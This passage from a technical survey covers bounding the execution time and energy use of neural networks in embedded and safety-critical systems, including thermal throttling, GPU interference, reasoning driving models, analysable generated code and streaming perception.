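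Many energy models aren't designed to cover the data that takes the most energy to process. *ENTRA* (2016), a report on a research project about software energy use, describes models built from average measurements on random data. These models are useful for comparing programs, but a run can exceed their estimates if its data takes more energy to process.

*EnergyAnalyzer* (Wegener, Nikov and colleagues, 2023) combines energy models with methods from static timing analysis. AbsInt, which makes the tool, says its estimates typically differ from the underlying energy models by less than 1%. This suggests that the tool applies the models accurately, but a safe bound also requires a model that covers the worst case. AbsInt says developers have used the tool to choose between versions of a neural network, for which an accurate comparison may be enough.

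### Differences between chips and the effect of other devices

Two chips of the same type normally need the same number of cycles for the same work, but they may use different amounts of energy. Trilla and colleagues cite a threefold difference in power between chips from one manufacturing process and a twentyfold difference in static power between chips from another. Power also depends on temperature; in their example, a program drew up to 3.5 times as much power when the temperature rose by 100 degrees. The energy measured on one cool chip is therefore not an upper bound for every chip in use.

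They also doubt that static models can give tight bounds for complex processors, because manufacturers keep many of the necessary figures secret. They consider models useful early in a design and measurements more promising later. Engineers who rely on measurements still have to allow for chips that are hotter, older or less efficient than the ones they tested.

Other devices in a system can use far more energy than the processor. *Whole-System Worst-Case Energy-Consumption Analysis for Energy-Constrained Real-Time Systems* (Wägemann, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) describes a small battery-powered system in which the processor draws 5.6 mA and the WiFi transceiver draws 87.6 mA. At 3.3 V, a 10 ms task uses about 0.18 mJ if only the processor is on and about 3.1 mJ if the transceiver is on too.

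A task may run with the transceiver on because another task left it on. Suppose a low-priority task turns on the transceiver to send a message, and an urgent task interrupts before the transceiver is turned off. While the urgent task runs, the system uses about 17 times as much energy as it would with the transceiver off. Lower-priority tasks do not add to an urgent task's response time in the earlier formula, but an energy analysis has to include them.

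Engineers can get a safe bound by assuming that every device is always on, but the bound is far too high if the transceiver runs for only a few seconds a day. Wägemann and colleagues instead divide the code into parts during which no device is switched on or off. They work out which combinations of tasks and active devices can occur, and multiply each part's WCET by the highest power possible in that combination. The path calculation then finds the sequence that uses the most energy.

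### Estimating energy with machine learning

Engineers who lack a detailed energy model can try to learn one from measurements. WORTEX, the toolkit that Reymond and colleagues built to predict the execution times of blocks, also predicts their energy use. The researchers took 30,000 blocks from public C programs and ran them on an MSP430FR5969, which has a three-stage pipeline and no data cache. They placed each block in memory to cause as many instruction-cache misses as possible, and emptied the pipeline before running the block. They measured each block 100 times and kept the highest value.

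They trained three kinds of model on 80% of the blocks and tested them on the rest. During training, an underestimate counted 99 times as much as an overestimate of the same size in one setting, and 99,999 times as much in a more cautious one. The table gives the results for energy.

| Model | Average error (99 times) | Blocks underestimated | Average error (99,999 times) | Blocks underestimated |
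|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 58.0% | 0.52% | 97.3% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 39.8% | 0.65% | 97.3% | 0% |
| Neural network | 16.2% | 1.07% | 99.1% | 0% |

The cautious setting removed the underestimates, but its estimates averaged about twice the measured energy. The errors were smaller for four whole programs that the researchers could force to take their longest path. The cautious neural network overestimated the energy use of these programs by 5% to 30%.

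The energy estimates, like those of execution time, are not guaranteed bounds, although Reymond and colleagues call them safe. None of about 6,000 test blocks was underestimated, but at 95% confidence the true rate of underestimates could still be as high as one in 2,000. That figure assumes that new blocks resemble the tested ones. The researchers forced the worst case for the cache and pipeline but did not search for the data that would make a block use the most energy.

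They also used LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction to show which features raised or lowered it. For one block, the neural network in the less cautious setting had learned to associate a certain subtraction instruction with lower energy use, although the processor's documentation implied the opposite. The instruction was rare in the training data, and adding more data corrected the mistake.

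Huybrechts (2022), in *Machine Learning-based Hybrid Worst-Case Resource Analysis for Embedded Software and Neural Networks*, extends this kind of prediction to neural networks. He splits a network into blocks and predicts the time and energy each block needs, so engineers can find design problems before installing the network on the hardware.

### When heat slows the computation

Energy use can also affect timing. Computation heats a chip, and the heat increases its static power, which heats the chip further. Many processors lower their clock frequency when they get too hot, a response called thermal throttling. Trilla and colleagues say engineers need evidence that such power controls won't make software exceed its time budget.

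Suppose a neural network needs 30 million cycles for each image and has a deadline of 40 ms. At 1 GHz it takes 30 ms. If the chip gets hot and lowers its clock to 600 MHz, the same 30 million cycles take 50 ms and the network misses its deadline. A short test on a cool board would not reveal the problem. Inputs that make a network compute more, including ones an attacker has crafted, can increase both heat and running time.

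A slower clock reduces power but may increase the energy used per image. If the chip draws 4 W of dynamic power and 1 W of static power at 1 GHz, processing one image uses 5 W × 30 ms = 150 mJ. At 600 MHz and the same voltage, dynamic power falls to 2.4 W, and the image uses 3.4 W × 50 ms = 170 mJ. If the chip also lowers its voltage by 20%, and static power falls in proportion to voltage, the image uses about 117 mJ.

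Engineers can allow for throttling by calculating the running time at the lowest clock frequency the chip may drop to. They can also fix the clock at a frequency that the cooling can sustain on the hottest day. Both methods plan for a lower speed than the computer could reach in a short test, but meeting the deadline no longer depends on how long the computer has been running.

### Inference on intermittent power

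Some devices have no battery. They collect energy from light, movement or radio signals, store it in a capacitor and compute in short bursts. Their programs have to save their progress before the power fails. Reymond and colleagues explain that a compiler can use WCEC bounds to place the save points so that the stored energy always lasts until the next one. If one stretch of code needs more energy than the capacitor can hold, the device may restart that stretch forever.

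Engineers can't tell from a bound on consumption when more energy will arrive. In *Zygarde*, Islam and Nirjon (2020) describe an early system that accounts for this uncertainty when it schedules inference, meaning runs of a trained neural network. After each layer of the network, Zygarde compares the result with a typical result for each possible answer. If one answer fits much better than the next best, the remaining layers become optional. Harder inputs need more layers than easy ones, which may need only one.

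To describe the energy supply, Islam and Nirjon studied solar and radio harvesters for two months and used existing data on people's footsteps. They found that energy arrives in bursts, since someone who is walking now will probably still be walking a few minutes later. They summarise this pattern with a number, *η*, which is 1 for a constant supply and 0 for one with no apparent pattern. Zygarde runs optional layers only if *η* times the stored energy reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 60 mJ and the capacitor holds 80 mJ, optional layers can run when *η* is 0.9 but not when it is 0.5.

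Islam and Nirjon report that Zygarde scheduled 9% to 34% more jobs than a scheduler that always chose the job with the earliest deadline. Stopping early reduced execution time by 5% to 26%.

Zygarde is meant for soft deadlines and does not guarantee that results will arrive on time. Its energy figures for each small piece of code come from measurements, which may miss the worst case. Its test of whether jobs can meet their deadlines uses the average length of a power outage. For example, if the mandatory work needs 60% of the processor's time and outages last three minutes on average, the test requires outages to start at least 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5 minutes apart. A single hour-long outage would still delay every job due in that hour. A safety-critical function would need a guaranteed minimum supply, such as a reserve battery large enough for its worst-case energy consumption (WCEC).

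## Why the running time of a learned component varies

A feed-forward neural network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, and each layer performs the same operations on every input. For example, a layer that turns 100 numbers into 50 computes each output as a weighted sum of all 100 inputs, so it needs 50 × 100 = 5,000 multiplications whether the network's input is a photograph of an empty road or a crowded crossing.

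Layers that process images are usually larger but just as regular. Suppose a layer applies 16 filters at every pixel of a 32 × 32 image. Each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so it needs 27 multiplications at each position, and the whole layer needs 32 × 32 × 16 × 27 = 442,368. This layer has only one possible path, compared with 1,024 for the program that averaged ten temperature readings.

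This regularity supports Agrawal and colleagues' simplifying assumption that running times are nearly fixed. Alcon, Brando and colleagues, who studied Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo in *Main Sources of Variability and Non-Determinism in AD Software*, also regard matrix multiplication as regular. One exception they mention is that some processors skip multiplications by zero, but they expect this to matter little because the network's weights are fixed and successive camera images are similar.

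Measured running times can also be very consistent. *GDEV-AI* (2026) reports a median of about 24.8 ms for ResNet-50, a network that classifies images, on a recent Intel server processor, with 99% of runs taking no more than about 25.0 ms. On an older processor the two figures were 210 and 212 ms, which is about as consistent. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) derives a WCET instead of relying on measurements, for a network that drives a car around a race track and runs on a processor designed for predictable timing.

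### Delays from the hardware and system software

A fixed amount of work can take varying amounts of time because other programs compete for the processor and memory. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) tested MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Super. This board has an ordinary processor (CPU) and a graphics processing unit (GPU), which share the same memory. The GPU has many small arithmetic units that suit matrix multiplication. Swami ran the network on each processor while other programs kept the board busy, and set a limit of 100 ms per image.

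| Processor and load | Mean time (ms) | 99% of runs finished within (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, with or without load | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| CPU, no other load | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| CPU, 25% load | 33.4 | 111.4 |
| CPU, combined load | 104.0 | 165.1 |

The combined load kept the CPU 75% busy, filled half the memory and added Bluetooth traffic and disk writes. Even at 25% load, when the average run took only a third of the time limit, at least one run in a hundred exceeded it. The network's output on the CPU was the same every time, so testing only its accuracy would not have revealed the late runs.

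The GPU and CPU versions used different software and numerical precision, and only the GPU times included preparing the image, so the GPU's lead has several causes. The CPU's slowdown under load does not depend on the comparison with the GPU.

In another experiment on a Jetson Orin Nano, inference on the CPU took from about 80 to 250 ms. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) reports that the measuring equipment registered some slow runs as the long pulse that marked the start of a recording, so the researchers had to lengthen that pulse to one second.

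Percentiles leave out the slowest runs. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for driving computers, uses the time within which 99.9% of runs finish. A higher percentile would need more runs, and the benchmark's designers wanted a test to take about a day instead of weeks. If a network processes ten images a second, the remaining 0.1% is 36 runs an hour.

Engineers often cannot control the order in which a GPU runs its work. In *curtSCHED*, Zhang and Mueller consider a car whose GPU detects objects while it also trains a network on new data. The GPU's scheduling policy is fixed, and a kernel (one unit of GPU work) can delay others from the same program until it finishes. If the detector consists of ten 3 ms kernels and a 5 ms training kernel runs before each one, detection takes 80 ms instead of 30 ms, although the detector does no extra arithmetic. Manufacturers also keep much of the scheduling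 software secret, so engineers cannot analyse it as they would their own code.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that GPUs and the software frameworks that run networks are designed for good average speed rather than a short worst-case running time. They say delays vary even more when several networks share an accelerator. Swami found no such effect when running MobileNetV2 alongside up to four other programs on the GPU, but that network is small and the result may not hold for larger ones.

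Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, found that the running time of YOLOv3, a larger network that detects objects, varied more when another network competed with it. They used a Jetson AGX Xavier, which has the same chip as one of NVIDIA's automotive computers. The standard deviation of the running time was 2% of the mean when YOLOv3 ran alone and 15% when it had competition. Scheduling by deadline increased the variation, to 13% even when YOLOv3 ran alone. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because the scheduler did not stop runs that had passed their deadline.

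Delivering the image to the network also takes time. Liu and colleagues sent 6.2 MB camera images to several programs at once through two versions of ROS, which is widely used to connect the parts of a robot's software. ROS 1 copies the image for each recipient in turn. ROS 2 can send at most 64 KB at a time, so it splits each image into about a hundred pieces and reassembles them. With eight recipients, four got the image fairly quickly and four waited much longer.

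Small delays can grow as results pass from one program to the next. Suppose a planner reads the latest list of obstacles every 100 ms. A list that arrives 1 ms too late waits another 99 ms, and a newer list may replace it in the meantime. Alcon and colleagues describe delays growing in this way in Apollo, which drops some messages because newer ones have arrived.

Two boards of the same model may also run at different speeds. *Snowflakes at the Edge* reports that supposedly identical Jetson AGX boards do not stay within the narrow tolerance that buyers expect. Hapka and Ernst (2025), in *Managing Timing Uncertainties in Worst-Case Design of Machine Learning Applications*, also found timing differences between chips of the same series, on the Jetson AGX Xavier and on recent Intel hardware. Engineers therefore can't assume that the longest running time they measure for a network on one board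 applies to the others, and even a single board may slow down when it gets hot. Hapka and Ernst propose using the duplicate computers that safety-critical systems already contain to mask an unexpectedly slow run on one of them.

### Work that depends on the scene

A learned component often includes ordinary code as well as the network's layers. In an object detector, the network usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object, and ordinary code then removes the duplicates. A simple method compares every pair of boxes, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* boxes. Going from 100 boxes to 1,000 therefore increases the number of comparisons about a hundredfold, from 4,950 to 499,500.

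How much the running time varies with the scene depends on the detector. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then examines each of them, so its work changes with the scene. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 (1 is a perfect correlation) between the number of objects it detected and the time it spent on processing after the network had run. YOLOv3 works in one stage with a fixed number of candidate boxes, and its correlation was 0.43.

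Among the networks Liu and colleagues tested, lane detectors varied most in running time. LaneNet, which groups pixels into lane markings, took 82 ms on average and less than 160 ms in over 95% of runs, but its longest run took 340 ms. Liu and colleagues do not name the device for these figures. Deeplabv3, which labels every pixel in an image, took 149 ms on average, and its longest and shortest runs differed by only 19 ms.

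If a scheduler reserved 340 ms for every LaneNet run, more than half of that time would usually go unused. Liu and colleagues consider a deadline set this way safe but wasteful. It may not be safe, since a scene with more candidate pixels could take longer than 340 ms.

A detector can run faster because the scene is harder to see. Liu and colleagues added simulated rain to their images, up to 200 mm per hour. In the heaviest rain, the average time of PINet, another lane detector, fell from 228.9 to 190.4 ms, and that of Faster R-CNN fell from 320.7 to 309.1 ms. The rain hid lanes and objects, so both networks proposed fewer of them and had less to process. An engineer who looked only at the timing would see this as an improvement.

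In Apollo, the running time also depends on the type and position of the objects. A pedestrian in front of the car requires different processing from one on the pavement. The software also stores objects from earlier images and matches them to objects in new images. The same image can therefore take longer to process after images of a busy street than after images of an empty one, so engineers need to test sequences of images as well as single images.

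Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, adds another source of variation. The number of pulses that return depends on the surroundings, and a program that processes each measured point does more work when more pulses return. Alcon and colleagues expect similar variation from sensors that process only the changing parts of an image.

These delays may occur when a quick response matters most. A crowded crossing contains many objects, and a car may suddenly have to brake there. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues argue in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that a missed deadline can matter far more during a large, rapid correction than when the system is stable. A low average rate of missed deadlines is therefore weak evidence of safety if most misses occur in busy scenes.

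### Networks that do different amounts of work

Some networks can stop early when the answer seems clear, as Zygarde does to save energy. Suppose 90% of inputs leave the network after 10 ms and the rest need all its layers, which take 40 ms. The average is 13 ms, but the worst-case execution time is still 40 ms, so engineers have to reserve 40 ms for every input.

Other networks contain many groups of parameters, known as experts, and use only a few of them for each input. If they always use the same number of experts of the same size, the number of multiplications stays the same, but the running time can still vary because the processor may have to fetch some experts from slower memory.

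A network may also use random numbers to estimate how uncertain its answer is. Alcon and colleagues note that such a network may report different objects for the same image, which changes how long the rest of the software takes. They still consider these estimates essential for reliable networks, so designers may have to accept less regular timing.

### Models that write before they act

Some recent driving and robot models write a short explanation of the scene before they choose an action. They produce this text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each token normally needs another pass through a large network. If each token takes time *t* and everything else takes time *F*, a run with *N* tokens takes

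*F* + *N* · *t*

*FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model with 10 billion parameters, needed 717 ms per step on an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, a powerful workstation GPU. About 16 tokens of reasoning took 272 ms of that time, or roughly 18 ms each. A 717 ms step would leave 33 ms of the 750 ms available in the earlier braking example, and two more reasoning tokens would use that up.

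*Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) reports longer times for other driving models. AutoVLA took 9.31 seconds when it wrote its planned path as text, long enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel 186 m. It took 3.95 seconds with special tokens for actions, and 1.31 seconds after further training. Curious-VLA, whose reasoning includes an explanation of about 100 words, took 1.57 seconds. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes inference in under 50 ms as a requirement such models had not yet met.

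Li and colleagues reduced Alpamayo's running time to 151 ms with little change in accuracy. Their system reuses work from earlier camera images, skips half of the eight steps that calculate the car's path and stores numbers less precisely. To generate text faster, a small model drafts several tokens at once and the large model checks them together. The large model accepts 5.6 tokens at a time on average, which cuts the time to generate the text to 58 ms.

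Speculative decoding raises average speed but does not guarantee a faster worst case. If the large model rejects nearly every draft, it generates text almost one token at a time, and the drafting adds to the delay. In *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, Dinh (2026) made the reasoning step about four times as fast by leaving the original model to handle only unexpected situations. The slow runs are therefore likely to occur in unusual scenes, where the car may have the least time to spare.

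Designers can limit the delay by setting a maximum number of tokens. With a maximum of 20, Alpamayo would need about 800 ms without Li and colleagues' improvements. That figure is only as reliable as the timing measurements it is based on. The system must also still act safely if the text stops mid-sentence.

Another way is to generate less text. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) replaces free-form explanations with a compact set of tokens that describe driving decisions. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses internal codes for possible actions and their outcomes, and reports faster inference than with text. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) produces a group of actions in one parallel step, so at least the actions need not be generated token by token.

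*TacitVLA* (2026) removes the wait altogether. The model still generates reasoning, but the part that chooses the current action does not use it. In tests on robot and driving tasks, it performed about as well as a version that waited for its reasoning, and was up to 3.4 times as fast. This looks like the most promising of these approaches for predictable timing, because long reasoning no longer delays the action. On some tasks, however, the reasoning text serves as the robot's memory, so a late entry might still affect a later decision.

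The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) recommends long reasoning only for the rare scenes that need it, and describes systems in which a fast controller keeps running while a slower model reasons. Without such a controller, limiting long reasoning to those scenes reduces the average delay but not the longest delay.

### Inputs designed to slow the computation

An attacker can exploit any step whose running time depends on the input. A manipulated image might make a detector propose many objects that are not there, so that removing duplicates takes longer. Other inputs might prevent an early exit or make a model write more text. The final answer may still be correct, in which case checking its accuracy would not reveal the attack.

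Even unoptimised inputs can affect running time. When Liu and colleagues gave PINet images made of random pixels, its running time changed significantly because it had more candidate lane pixels to process. The running times of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN did not change significantly. An attacker who searched for slow inputs could presumably do more harm.

The harm an attack could do depends on the component's design. In the early-exit example, an attacker could raise the time from an average of 13 ms to 40 ms but no further. At Alpamayo's original speed, generating 64 tokens instead of 16 would add more than 800 ms, and without a limit on length the text could go on much longer. The extra computation also uses energy, so an attack could drain a battery even if the device met all its deadlines.

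Designers can limit the number of boxes or tokens and stop a run that takes too long. These limits bound the delay but can cause other errors. If a detector keeps only its 100 most confident boxes and an attacker fills the list with false ones, the detector may discard the box around a real pedestrian. Nesti and colleagues' system can switch to a simpler controller when the network is late, so an attack that delays the network may reduce performance without causing a loss of control.

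### Which components have regular timing

Whether a component's timing is regular depends on everything it does between receiving an input and delivering a result. The table applies when the hardware stays the same and no other program competes for it.

| Component | What changes the amount of work | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with fixed layers | Almost nothing | The layers themselves |
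| One-stage detector | Removing duplicate boxes | The set number of candidate boxes |
| Two-stage detector or lane detector | Number of candidates in the scene | A maximum number of candidates |
| Object tracker | Current and earlier objects | A maximum number of tracked objects |
| Network with early exits | Difficulty of the input | The full set of layers |
| Model that writes before acting | Length of the text | A maximum number of tokens |

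Agrawal and colleagues' assumption of nearly fixed running times therefore suits the classifier and largely suits the one-stage detector. It suits the others only if designers treat every run as if it took the maximum time. Engineers can still find a bound for some components with irregular timing. The running time of a network with early exits varies far more than that of ResNet-50, but its longest run involves a known number of operations. A model that writes text has no such maximum until someone limits the length of its output.

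## Building neural networks whose running time can be bounded

A network with fixed layers does the same arithmetic for every input, but engineers still can't bound its running time if the software around it is too complicated to analyse. Many devices run their networks with a program such as TensorFlow Lite that can load many different networks. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* explains that a timing tool has to turn the machine code into a control-flow graph, and that the code has to run on a processor with predictable timing. TensorFlow Lite is unsuitable because it depends on Linux and frees unused memory in the background, so extra work can start while the network is running.

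### From a trained network to an analysable program

The alternative is to generate a small C program that can run only one network. The number of layers, their sizes and their weights do not change after training, so the generator can write them into the program as constants.

The program for the earlier layer that turns 100 numbers into 50 has an outer loop that repeats 50 times and an inner loop that repeats 100 times. Each inner step multiplies one input by one weight and adds the result to a sum. If an inner step takes at most 8 cycles and each output needs another 20, the layer takes at most 50 × (100 × 8 + 20) = 41,000 cycles. The timing tool finds both loop limits in the code, so nobody has to supply them by hand.

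The program also reserves all its memory in advance. A program that requests memory while running may have to search for a free block, and how long that takes depends on earlier allocations and releases.

After computing a weighted sum, a layer usually applies an activation function. Some of these are simple, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, but the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, needs an exponential. In *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues (2025) replaced the sigmoid with a table of 256 stored values and a short calculation for inputs that fall between table entries.

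The number format can matter even more. Networks normally use floating-point numbers, which store a number's digits separately from the position of its point. A processor without circuits for this format needs long software routines whose running time may depend on the numbers. Fixed-point arithmetic keeps the point in the same place, so the processor can work with whole numbers. For example, with 16 binary digits after the point, the program stores 1.5 as 98,304, which is 1.5 × 65,536.

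### The racing car and its 100 ms deadline

*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* applied this method to a small racing car that steers by lidar. Its network has 24,320 connections and has to produce an output every 100 ms. At its top speed of 2.4 m/s, the car travels 24 cm in that time. One late output causes a small steering error, but repeated delays could make the car crash.

The researchers compiled the generated code for Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis, running at 50 MHz. The timing tool's upper bound for each run was 82.83 ms with fixed-point arithmetic and 3,235.39 ms with floating-point arithmetic. The car could travel almost 8 m in the longer time. Floating-point timing is hard to predict, so real runs might have been much shorter than the bound, but the researchers could not guarantee that they would meet the deadline.

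The guaranteed time leaves about 17 ms for everything else that must happen between outputs. A larger network such as LeNet-5, an image classifier with 60,000 parameters, would not fit, because its fixed-point bound on the same processor was 751.84 ms.

The researchers also ran the racing network a million times on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. TensorFlow Lite averaged 0.096 ms per run, and its longest run took 2.269 ms. The generated code averaged 0.98 ms, about ten times as long, but its longest run took 1.401 ms. Both maxima are only observations, because the Raspberry Pi doesn't allow the kind of analysis that Patmos does.

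Cerioli and colleagues used Patmos to run a much larger network, which has about three million parameters and removes background noise from speech. They stored each of its numbers in 8 bits and removed the remaining floating-point operations. This cut the running time from 12.1 billion cycles in an emulator to 28.6 million on the board. The timing tool's bound was 64.4 million cycles, or 2.25 times the measured time.

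Much of that gap probably comes from the data cache. The tool could not determine which addresses the program would read, so it counted all 1.7 million reads as cache misses. Waiting for data accounts for 36.5 million of the 64.4 million cycles.

Cerioli and colleagues write that the network meets its deadline, but they don't say what the deadline is. One run took 357 ms on their 80 MHz board. If the device samples speech at the common rate of 16,000 times a second, the network's input format implies a new piece of sound every 16 ms. The board would then be more than 20 times too slow for live conversation. The experiment is better evidence that existing tools can analyse a network of this size than that a hearing aid could use it.

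### Generated code for aircraft

The French aerospace laboratory ONERA developed the code generator ACETONE with Airbus and the University of Toulouse. It turns a trained network into C code that engineers can trace back to the network's description and analyse for its worst-case execution time (WCET). In *ACETONE*, De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022) start from the problem that no accepted development process gives machine learning the confidence expected of other safety-critical software.

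The code also has to compute the same function as the trained network, because otherwise tests of the network would be poor evidence about the program on the aircraft. An early presentation of the work, *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems*, reports maximum errors between zero and about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for four networks, about the size of ordinary rounding errors. Converting a network to fixed-point or 8-bit numbers can change its outputs by more than that. Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge that converting their network added errors to its output and might affect sound quality. Engineers therefore have to test the converted version too, and a guaranteed running time doesn't help them judge whether its outputs are correct.

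Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) adapted the tool for multi-core processors in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*. They write that aviation is moving to such processors but is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators. Their version treats each layer as a task with its own WCET and assigns it to a core before the program runs. When one core needs another's result, the sender copies the data into a shared array and changes a flag. The receiver waits for that change, copies the data out and changes the flag again to signal that the array can be reused.

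They tested this on a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier in which some layers form parallel branches. Using four cores instead of one reduced the bound for the whole network by only 8%, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles. The bound for the part with parallel branches fell by 46%, but two large layers before the branches account for 83% of the single-core total, and the generator doesn't divide a layer between cores. Even if the branched part took no time, the total would fall by only about 17%.

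Dividing the large layers into smaller operations would allow more parallel work but make the schedule harder to calculate. An exact solver already took 54 minutes or more on average for test graphs with 50 tasks, although an approximate method was much faster.

The bounds do not apply to the board that Aït-Aïssa and colleagues used. Their timing tool had no model of the board's processor, so they calculated the bounds for a different ARM-based chip. They took ten measurements on the board and again found an 8% gain overall, but only 31% in the branched part. They also covered interference between cores with a safety margin instead of analysing it. An aircraft manufacturer would still need a timing model of the actual processor and a justification for the margin.

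### A processor with a timetable for its memory

Interference also makes it hard to bound a network's running time on a GPU. *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker, 2024) proposes hardware that avoids this interference. RISC-V is an open set of processor instructions, and a vector processor can apply one instruction to many numbers at once.

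Each worker core in this design has its own local memory and cannot access any other. The program controls what this memory holds, whereas a cache selects its contents automatically. A separate management core controls all transfers between the local memories and the large main memory. Each local memory has two connections, so new data can arrive while the core is computing.

A compiler divides the network into pieces small enough for the local memories and assigns them to cores. Another tool calculates a WCET for each piece, and the compiler then sets a time for every computation and transfer. Suppose two cores each have one piece to compute. Loading a piece's data takes at most 3 ms, computing it at most 6 ms and fetching the result at most 1 ms.

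| Time (ms) | Transfer | Core 1 | Core 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Data to core 1 | Waits | Waits |
| 3–6 | Data to core 2 | Computes | Waits |
| 6–9 | None | Computes | Computes |
| 9–10 | Result from core 1 | Finished | Computes |
| 10–12 | None | Finished | Computes |
| 12–13 | Result from core 2 | Finished | Finished |

The whole job takes at most 13 ms. Only one transfer happens at a time, so the cores never compete for main memory and the bound needs no allowance for interference.

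The compiler can plan this timetable because an ordinary feed-forward network moves the same data in the same order for every input. A network that skips layers or zeros depending on the input would need further assumptions.

The 2024 paper describes work in progress and contains no measurements. In *MultiVic*, Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues (2025) built and measured several versions of the design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. They multiplied two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, since most of the work in an image network is matrix multiplication. The version with eight worker cores, which they judged the best, took a median of about 728.5 million cycles, or 7.3 seconds at 100 MHz. Doubling the cores to 16 brought little improvement and crowded the wiring, which lowered the maximum clock frequency from 168 to 118 MHz.

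Over 100 runs, the times varied very little compared with the median. The remaining variation came from main memory, whose access times vary, so a timetable would have to allow for its slowest response.

By a rough calculation, the GPU in Swami's experiment was nearly 200 times as fast as this prototype. The matrix product needs 1.07 billion multiplications, so the prototype performed about 147 million a second. MobileNetV2 normally needs about 300 million multiplications per image and took 10.6 ms on the GPU, which works out to about 28 billion a second. The two devices did different work, and a purpose-made chip would run much faster than an FPGA, but some of the gap would probably remain.

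Kirschner and colleagues programmed the matrix test by hand and started each piece of work as soon as the previous one finished, instead of following a schedule. They left the compiler for whole networks to future work. The measurements support the claim that the hardware's timing is steady, but they don't yet include a complete network running to a schedule.

### Scoring a result when it arrives

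Even when a network's running time is bounded, its output can be out of date by the time it arrives, because the world changes while the network is computing. Accuracy tests usually compare a detector's output with the image it was given, regardless of how long the detector took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) introduced streaming accuracy, which compares the latest available output with the state of the world at each moment.

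Suppose a cyclist 1.8 m long crosses the road at 5 m/s. Detector A locates the cyclist perfectly but takes 100 ms. Detector B takes 30 ms but places the cyclist 0.1 m too far back. Each detector starts on a new image as soon as it finishes the last one, and its old answer stays in use until the new one is ready.

| Detector | Error in the image | Error when the answer arrives | Error just before the next answer |
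|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| B | 0.10 m | 0.25 m | 0.40 m |

Suppose an answer counts as correct if the overlap between the reported and true positions is at least half of the total length they cover. For this cyclist, that allows an error of up to 0.6 m. Detector A's answer is correct for only 20 of every 100 ms, so it scores 20%, while B scores 100%. Both would score 100% in a conventional test with the same rule.

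A faster detector may miss more objects, and *Towards Streaming Perception* found that a "sweet spot" between speed and accuracy gives the highest streaming score. It also found that a detector can sometimes do better by waiting for the next image. Suppose a camera delivers an image every 40 ms and the detector needs 70 ms to process one. When the detector finishes its first image, the newest one is 30 ms old, so starting on it at once would produce an answer that is 100 ms out of date. Waiting 10 ms for the next image would produce an answer that is only 70 ms out of date. Always waiting in this way reduces the average age of the latest answer from 120 to 110 ms.

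A predictable running time can also make a detector more accurate, because the detector can predict where objects will be when its answer is ready. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) describes how a slow detector may give no answer for the second image and have its answer for the first compared with the third. If the detector always finishes before the next image arrives, it only has to predict one image ahead. *DaDe* (2022) points out that this prediction fails when processing takes longer than planned. If a detector allows for a 30 ms delay but takes 100 ms, its prediction for the cyclist will be 0.35 m behind.

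*Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the test to detectors that estimate 3D positions from camera images. The delay varies at random, and the detector has to supply predictions for several future moments without further lengthy computation. This test is closer to the conditions in a car than one with a fixed delay, although a good average score still doesn't limit the error in any single scene.

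### Stopping the computation at a deadline

*Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) found that the best balance between speed and accuracy depends on the surroundings, so its method adjusts the balance at run time. Another way to adjust it is to have a network produce a rough answer quickly and improve it while time remains. Real-time engineers call this imprecise computation, in which each task has a mandatory part that must finish and optional parts that the scheduler can drop.

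An anytime network can supply an answer at several points before its last layer. It resembles the early-exit network described earlier, except that where it stops can also depend on the time available, not just on the input. In that earlier example, engineers had to reserve 40 ms for every input. If they accept the first exit's answer as the minimum, they can reserve the 10 ms needed to reach it and treat the other 30 ms as optional.

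Yao, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Scheduling Real-time Deep Learning Services as Imprecise Computations*, built a system for a GPU that classifies images sent by several devices. They divided a ResNet into three stages of several layers each and trained it to give an answer and a confidence after each stage. The confidence is its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The GPU always finishes a stage it has started, and between stages the scheduler decides which image to process next.

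The scheduler looks for the number of stages per image that gives the highest total confidence without missing a deadline. Before running a stage, it has to guess how much that stage will help. The most successful rule assumed that each stage halves the distance to certainty. If the current confidence is *R*, the predicted value is

*R* + 0.5(1 − *R*)

Suppose two images have completed their first stage, and each further stage takes 10 ms. Image A is due in 20 ms and has a confidence of 0.90, while image B is due in 25 ms and has a confidence of 0.40. There is time for two more stages.

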